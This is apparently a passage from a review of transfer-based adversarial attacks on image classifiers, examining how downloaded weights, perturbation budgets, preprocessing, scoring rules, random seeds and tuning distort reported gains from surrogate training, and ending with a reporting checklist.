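The weights downloaded under a name such as "ResNet50" can differ between releases of a software library, so two studies that report the same surrogate may have used different networks. Choices like this get little attention in most papers, but some affect the result as much as the training choice under test.

### Hidden recipes in published weights

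Studies that compare a grid of training settings usually train their own baseline, while benchmarks tend to use downloaded weights. For TA-Bench, Li and colleagues took their ten main models from timm, a public collection of trained image classifiers. Three of these, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, are vision transformers with nearly the same architecture. DeiT-B was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs with heavy augmentation, while BEiT-B was first trained to fill in masked parts of images. Any difference in how well the three work as surrogates is therefore probably due to training, although a results table lists them as if they were different architectures.

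The SAM transformers tested by Zhang and colleagues show how large such differences can be. Under plain PGD at 16/255, images from the usual ViT-B/16 fooled the six targets 38.9% of the time on average, compared with 39.3% for the usual ViT-B/32, which cuts the image into larger patches. The SAM versions reached 60.6% and 55.0%, respectively. Changing the weights therefore raised the rate by 22 points for ViT-B/16 and 16 points for ViT-B/32, while changing the patch size with the usual weights shifted it by 0.4 points. SAM is only part of the change in weights, since the pretraining and augmentation differ too.

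The same problem now affects ResNets. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, has updated its ResNet weights to versions trained with stronger augmentation. Wang and colleagues describe the new weights as more robust and recommend them for evaluation, but they don't compare the old and new weights as surrogates. No such comparison seems to have been published, although it would require no training. Modern ImageNet recipes often include Mixup and CutMix. If the new weights were trained with them, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNette results suggest that they will be worse surrogates than the old ones, and that studies using them as the baseline will find larger gains from other kinds of training.

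If a baseline's training recipe is unknown, a comparison could greatly overstate a method's gain. In the grid, SAM gains 17.6 points over standard training against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A researcher who downloaded the surrogate trained with the mildest CutMix setting, mistook it for a standard one and compared it with a SAM surrogate trained without CutMix would report a gain of 51.1 points, about two thirds of it from leaving out CutMix.

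Training both surrogates with the same script avoids the problem. When a method fine-tunes a downloaded network, a fair baseline is the same network fine-tuned for just as long, but without the component the method adds. Papers that download weights should also name the exact version. Wang and colleagues recommend `weights="DEFAULT"`, but the next update can change which weights the default loads.

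### Perturbation budgets that reverse a comparison

Against DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained with IR does worse than a standard one at a perturbation budget of 4/255 (63.7% versus 70.7%) but better at 8/255 (96.9% versus 93.0%). Whether IR appears to help or hurt in this comparison therefore depends on which budget is tested.

A rough sketch shows how this can happen. Suppose an attack of length $r$ raises the target's loss by about

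$$U(r)=a\,\mathcal{S}\,r-b\,\sigma\,r^2,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is gradient similarity, $\sigma$ is the surrogate's curvature, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. If surrogate 1 is better aligned with the target and surrogate 2 is smoother, their curves cross at

$$r^*=\frac{a\,(\mathcal{S}_1-\mathcal{S}_2)}{b\,(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)}.$$

Surrogate 1 is better below this length and surrogate 2 above it. If the two are equally well aligned, $r^*$ is zero and the smoother one should always do better. This fits the results for VGG16, where IR lowers the cosine similarity by only 0.002 and beats standard training at all three budgets. The sketch can explain the DenseNet121 results only if IR noticeably reduces the similarity.

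Zhang and colleagues' correlations with attack success point the same way. The table gives them for each target and budget.

| Target | Similarity, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Smoothness, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ResNet50 | 0.912 | 0.837 | 0.759 | 0.540 | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG16 | 0.924 | 0.878 | 0.816 | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.774 |
| CIFAR-10: InceptionV3 | 0.864 | 0.743 | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.630 | 0.732 |
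| CIFAR-10: DenseNet121 | 0.875 | 0.710 | 0.585 | 0.418 | 0.581 | 0.701 |
| ImageNette: VGG16 | 0.864 | 0.829 | 0.764 | 0.410 | 0.472 | 0.516 |
| ImageNette: DenseNet121 | 0.859 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.458 | 0.503 | 0.492 |
| ImageNette: MobileNetV2 | 0.789 | 0.766 | 0.780 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 0.625 |
| ImageNette: Xception | 0.753 | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.499 | 0.571 | 0.624 |

The shift from similarity to smoothness at larger budgets appears for all four CIFAR-10 targets, and at 16/255 smoothness has the higher correlation for InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. The pattern is weaker on ImageNette, where similarity has the higher correlation throughout, and that correlation hardly changes for three of the four targets.

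Rankings on ImageNette still depend on the budget. Against VGG16, SAM leads adversarial training by 22.8% to 14.7% at 4/255 but trails by 91.4% to 96.5% at 16/255. The same reversal occurs in targeted attacks, where SAM leads by 6.1% to 2.1% at 4/255 and trails by 76.0% to 84.7% at 16/255, so the ceiling at 100% doesn't cause it.

Success rates close to 100% hide differences between surrogates. Against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the six surrogates trained with a regularizer or a SAM pair range from 62.3% to 83.1% at 4/255, but only from 98.3% to 100.0% at 16/255. JR beats ER, the penalty on the weight gradient, by 9 points at the smaller budget and trails it by 1.3 at the larger. That 1.3-point gap is larger than it looks, because ResNet50 still labels 1.7% of the images correctly when JR is the surrogate, about four times the 0.4% for ER.

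A budget can also be too small. In targeted attacks on MobileNetV2 at 4/255, the standard ImageNette surrogate succeeds 0.6% of the time and SAM 2.3%, which leaves little room to rank anything below the standard surrogate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* therefore pairs its untargeted test at 4/255 with a targeted one at 16/255. The test at 16/255 is targeted because a large perturbation can spoil an image's content and cause errors in many models, even if they share no weakness, but is unlikely to push them all towards one class the attacker picked in advance.

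A control with random noise of the same size would test whether distortion alone explains a high untargeted score. If noise at 16/255 caused few errors in the target model, distortion alone could not be the explanation. Szegedy and colleagues included a noise control in their MNIST experiments, but it is not standard in later benchmarks.

### Preprocessing and saved images

Deployed classifiers usually preprocess an adversarial image before classifying it. In TA-Bench, the pipeline for a ResNet50 target resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and then crops it to the central 224 by 224, which removes 23% of the perturbed area. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which can partly cancel a perturbation that changes sign from one pixel to the next.

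Li and colleagues measured the effect of preprocessing with I-FGSM at 8/255 on a ResNet50 surrogate. Average target accuracy was 86.16% when they fed the images in directly and 87.79% when they applied each target's normal preprocessing. The error rate thus fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, a loss of about one successful attack in eight. They saw similar drops with other surrogates and attacks.

The attack may not have caused some of the misclassifications counted in those lost successes. Every target classifies the clean test images correctly, presumably with normal preprocessing. Without it, objects appear at a different scale, and a target could misclassify some of the clean images.

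A difference of 1.6 points is small compared with a 40-point gain from adversarial training, but it is large enough to make comparisons between papers less reliable. According to Li and colleagues, some earlier studies fed adversarial images into the targets without preprocessing, and others only resized them. Within one study, preprocessing affects every surrogate, so it biases a comparison only if some perturbations survive it better than others. Perturbations with larger, smoother patterns might survive better, which would favour the surrogates that produce them.

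Li and colleagues advise attackers to resize the image to the surrogate's usual input size without cropping it. If the attacker crops, the border gets no gradient and stays unperturbed, and a target model that uses more of the image then includes some of that clean border in its input.

Many studies also test images that exist only as decimal numbers in memory. Wang and colleagues recommend saving them as ordinary image files first, because a real attacker would have to. Saving in a lossless 8-bit format such as PNG rounds every pixel value to a whole level from 0 to 255. This moves each value by at most half a level, which is small next to a budget of 8 or 16 levels. The TA-Bench attack takes steps of exactly one level, so rounding would change nothing if the photograph started at whole levels. The 2026 benchmark's steps are 1.6 levels, so pixel values can land between levels.

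Rounding can also push a perturbation over the budget. Miller and Vosoughi used a limit of 0.05, which equals 12.75 levels. A change of that size rounds to 13 levels, which exceeds the limit, so each pixel in a saved image can change by at most 12 levels.

JPEG differs because it discards fine detail. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* lists JPEG compression among the defences that clean up an image before classification. Wang and colleagues mention PNG and JPEG as alternatives, but saving a study's images as JPEG adds a defence to every target.

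### What counts as a success

Suppose a target model misclassifies 400 of 1,000 clean images. An attack leaves those errors in place and fools the model on 60 of the other 600. Three common scoring methods would give very different results for this attack.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all 1,000 images that the target gets wrong | 46% |
| Share of the 600 initially correct images that it gets wrong | 10% |
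| That 10% divided by the success of a direct attack on the target, here 50% | 20% |

Wang and colleagues use the score in the first row. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests only images that all the compared models classify correctly, and for robust classifiers it also reports the normalized score in the last row. The normalization helps when comparing targets, because a low transfer rate may mean that a target is hard to fool even with full access to it. It divides all surrogates' scores against a given target by the same number, so it can't change their ranking against that target, but it can change an average over several targets by giving robust targets more weight.

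In the 2026 benchmark, most of the attack success against the adversarially trained target probably comes from errors the model already makes without an attack. Momentum fools this target 40.6% of the time, but plain I-FGSM reaches 39.7%, even though it fools the ViT target only 7.5% of the time. The lowest score of any untargeted attack against the robust model is 38.4%. Attacks of such different strength would be unlikely to score so similarly unless most of the errors were already there.

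If the clean error rate $e$ is close to that minimum, a raw score $s$ converts to a success rate on initially correct images of

$$\frac{s-e}{1-e}.$$

With $e=0.384$, momentum's 40.6% becomes about 4%, and the 70.8% of DRA, the distribution-based fine-tuning method, becomes about 53%. DRA's raw score is less than twice momentum's, but DRA may be more than ten times as effective against this target. The conversion is an estimate, because any perturbation of 16 levels might cause some errors in this model. Testing the target on the clean images would resolve this uncertainty.

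The conversion also shows that raw scores make the gains from training look smaller. If two surrogates differ by 20 points on the images that a target initially gets right, and the target misclassifies 40% of clean images, their raw scores differ by only 12 points.

If a benchmark removes initial errors by keeping only the images that every target classifies correctly, adding one weak classifier removes many images from the test for all the other targets, and the remaining images are probably easier than average. Success rates from before and after the addition are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues therefore report target accuracy, so that others can add a target later without recalculating the earlier results.

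The surrogate's errors can also affect the score. Zhang and colleagues count a transfer as successful only if the surrogate and the target both classify the clean image correctly and misclassify the perturbed one. Their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 appear to show a related effect. The table compares each surrogate's success against DenseNet121 at 16/255 with its clean accuracy, both as percentages.

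| Surrogate | PGD | AutoAttack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR | 99.9 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| SAM + IR | 100.0 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| JR | 99.7 | 92.1 | 94.5 |
| SAM | 100.0 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| SAM + JR | 100.0 | 94.9 | 95.2 |

AutoAttack's scores are 5 to 8 points lower, although it is supposed to be the stronger attack. For every surrogate except JR, they are within a point of the surrogate's clean accuracy. This is probably because AutoAttack's usual code skips images that the surrogate already misclassifies. Those images reach the target unperturbed, and the target classifies most of them correctly, so a surrogate with 92.7% accuracy could hardly score much above 93%.

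SAM with IR has lower clean accuracy than SAM, which would be enough to explain why it falls slightly behind under AutoAttack at this budget. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how well its perturbations transfer.

### Averages that include the surrogate

The 13-target averages in the 2026 benchmark include the ResNet50 that most of its attacks run on. Without ResNet50, momentum's average falls from 38.3% to 33.1%.

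The correction is smaller for methods that train a separate surrogate. The next table gives the average success rates (%) before and after removing the ResNet50.

| Method | What it changes | All 13 targets | Without the ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Baseline | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| Diversifying High-level Features (DHF) | Attack | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| Meta-Transfer Attack (MTA) | Training | 47.0 | 45.2 |
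| Dark Surrogate Model | Training | 58.3 | 56.3 |
| DRA | Training | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| OPS | Attack | 91.2 | 90.4 |

DHF randomly changes the network's internal features during the attack. MTA trains a surrogate so that attacks on it also fool other networks. DHF leads MTA by 2.4 points in the published average, but excluding the ResNet50 makes them level and increases DRA's advantage over momentum from 48 points to about 53.

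If the robust target's clean error rate is about 38%, its clean errors also add roughly 3 points to every method's 13-target average, however weak the attack.

### Seeds and test images

Surrogates trained the same way from different random seeds can transfer very differently. On ImageNette at 8/255, IR's success rate against VGG16 is 62.5%, with an error bar of 14.3 points over three seeds. Zhang and colleagues don't define their error bars, but each bar may be the distance from the average to the most extreme seed's result. Adding the bar to the ImageNette average gives a multiple of 0.2 in almost every case, as it would if this were true and the test had 500 images. One of the three IR surrogates would then have scored either 48.2% or 76.8%.

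Three runs with that spread have a standard deviation of 12 to 14 points, so their average has a standard error of 7 to 8. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about four standard errors each way, or more than 30 points. IR's lead over standard training, which scores 28.7%, is probably real, since IR also beats standard training on the other three targets. Its 4-point lead over SAM is very weak evidence that IR is better than SAM.

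Adding targets doesn't solve this problem. IR's error bars against the four ImageNette targets are 14.3, 9.0, 16.4 and 14.0 points, and all four come from the same three surrogates. If one surrogate transfers badly, it will probably do so against every target. Only more training runs can reduce this uncertainty. Comparisons between downloaded networks, such as the SAM transformers, usually have one set of weights on each side, so they can't measure it.

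Results also vary with the choice of test images. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained one surrogate and 100 targets on MNIST that differed only in their random initial weights. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images and measured the share of targets each version fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all adversarial images but only 0.02 among versions of the same original. Squaring the two figures shows that about 99% of the variance came from differences between the original images.

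A hundred perturbations of one photograph therefore provide little more information than one perturbation, and a large number of adversarial images can make results look more precise than they are. In the field test by Mao and colleagues, for instance, 36,000 adversarial images per task came from 200 originals. Katzir and Elovici used MNIST digits, which are much simpler than photographs, and an attack that stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so the exact proportion may not hold for photographs or other attacks.

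When two surrogates attack the same images, a paired comparison makes better use of the data. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the target is fooled only by surrogate A on 80 and only by surrogate B on 50. A leads by 3 points, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{80+50-(80-50)^2/1000}}{1000}\approx 1.1\ \text{points}.$$

If the two surrogates had attacked separate sets of 1,000 images with success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference would have been about 2.2 points. Using the same images for both removes much of the variation due to the choice of images, but not the variation due to training.

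### Tuning and training cost

If researchers try several strengths of a training choice and report the one that best fools their target models, part of the reported gain will be luck. If five strengths work equally well and their measured averages are independent, each with a standard error of 3 points, the highest will exceed the true value by about 3.5 points on average. With ten strengths, the excess is about 4.6 points.

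Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 surrogates with each regularizer at five strengths, but published transfer rates for only one strength per regularizer. They used the middle strength for IR and SAM, the second weakest for JR and the second strongest for ER, and don't explain how they chose them. The choice of strength could hardly account for SAM's 22-point gain against ResNet50 at 4/255, but it could matter for gaps of a few points between regularizers.

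Miller and Vosoughi used a sweep to check whether their undertraining result depended on the training settings. They repeated the experiment with five batch sizes from 32 to 512 and four starting learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5, scoring each by average accuracy over the same targets as before. The best epoch came well before the end of training in every case, so the effect is unlikely to be due to a lucky setting. If these scores were used to choose the best setting, a fair test of that setting would need new images and targets, as in *Going Further*.

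Training compute can also change how a comparison looks, and *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) lists it next to the success rates. The method, cSGLD, collects several networks during a single training run with a cyclical learning rate. The table shows I-FGSM results on ImageNet, with ResNet50s as both surrogates and targets.

| Surrogate | Training epochs | Gradient computations per attack | Success |
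|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 130 | 50 | 57.8% |
| cSGLD | 225 | 50 | 90.8% |
| 2 networks | 260 | 50 | 74.3% |
| 5 networks | 650 | 50 | 92.8% |
| 15 networks | 1,950 | 50 | 98.3% |

cSGLD has a lower success rate than five separately trained networks, but it comes within 2 points of them with about a third of the training. It also has a higher success rate than two networks that took longer to train. The attack uses the same amount of compute in every row, so the differences come from the surrogates.

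Epochs are a fair unit here because all the surrogates learn by ordinary gradient steps. They would be misleading for SAM and adversarial training, which compute extra gradients for every update, so comparisons that include those methods should count gradient computations instead. The total should also include the search for a good strength. If an attacker has to train five SAM surrogates to find the right radius, the gradient computations for all five count.

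### What to report with a training gain

For readers to interpret a gain from surrogate training, a paper should state:

- the source and version of all downloaded weights, and the full training recipe of the baseline
- results at two or more perturbation budgets, including one where the baseline is far from both 0% and 100%
- the preprocessing at each target and the file format of the adversarial images
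- each target's accuracy on the clean test images, and whether the score counts its existing errors
- the score for each target separately, and an average without the network that produced the images
- the number of training seeds and the meaning of the error bars
- the models and images behind every tuning decision
- the gradient computations for training, tuning and each attack
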